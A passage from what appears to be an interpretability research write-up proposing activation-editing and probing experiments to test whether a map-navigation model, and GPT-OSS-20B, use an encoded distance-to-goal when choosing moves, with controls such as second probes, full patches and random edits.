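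The third row concerns the step rule, the heuristic that Tong and colleagues propose. The rule depends on which neighbour is closest to the goal, so changing only the current node's encoded distance can't test it. The nodes to the north and south are 11 moves from the goal, and the dead end to the east is 13. A second edit should lower the eastern node's encoded distance from 13 to 3 and leave the others unchanged. A model that follows the step rule would then move east. This edit requires probes for the distance after each move, like those of Luo and colleagues.

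Ordinary patching, which copies the hidden state from another question, would not be selective enough for either edit. If that question has a displacement of (+4, 0) and an open route of four moves, the correct first move is always east, so the copied hidden state may already contain that choice. It would also contain the identities of two other nodes and the walls around them.

A researcher could search for the smallest change to a layer's activations that shifts the distance probe's prediction from the 11–12 class to the 3–4 class. They would then use other probes to check that the displacement, the two nodes and the next move appear unchanged at that layer. If the model then went east, later layers must have used the shorter distance to choose a different move. This search works with an MLP probe because it doesn't require a single direction for distance.

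A search like this may find an edit that changes the probe's output without affecting what the model does. The edit should therefore also produce the intended distance on a second, separately trained probe. Another check is to apply the edit at layer 3 and probe for distance at layer 5. If that probe also gives a distance of 3–4 moves, the edit has affected the model's later estimate and not just one probe's output.

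If the moves stay the same after the distance edit, the researcher needs to know whether any edit at that place could have changed them. Replacing the entire hidden state there with one from a question that has a different answer would test this. In GPT-OSS-20B, even this full patch had no effect when applied at a single layer, so a failed distance edit there would be uninformative. If the full patch changes the map model's moves and the distance edit does not, that would be much better evidence that the model chooses its moves without using this distance.

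Random edits of the same size would show how often general damage sends the model east. The researcher could also run the reverse experiment, changing the encoded distance from 4 to 12 on a question where the direct route is open and takes four moves. A model that combines distance with displacement should leave that route. A model that counts down should keep writing moves after it reaches the goal, until it has written twelve. Random damage is unlikely to produce exactly that number.

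Suitable questions may be hard to find, because the walls have to be ones the model has learned. A 50-by-50 map has 2,300 ordered pairs of nodes with a displacement of (+4, 0), and 9,200 if the goal can lie in any of the four compass directions, but few of these pairs may combine a dead end with a detour of 8 moves. If the released maps contain too few such pairs, a researcher could train a new model on maps built to include more.
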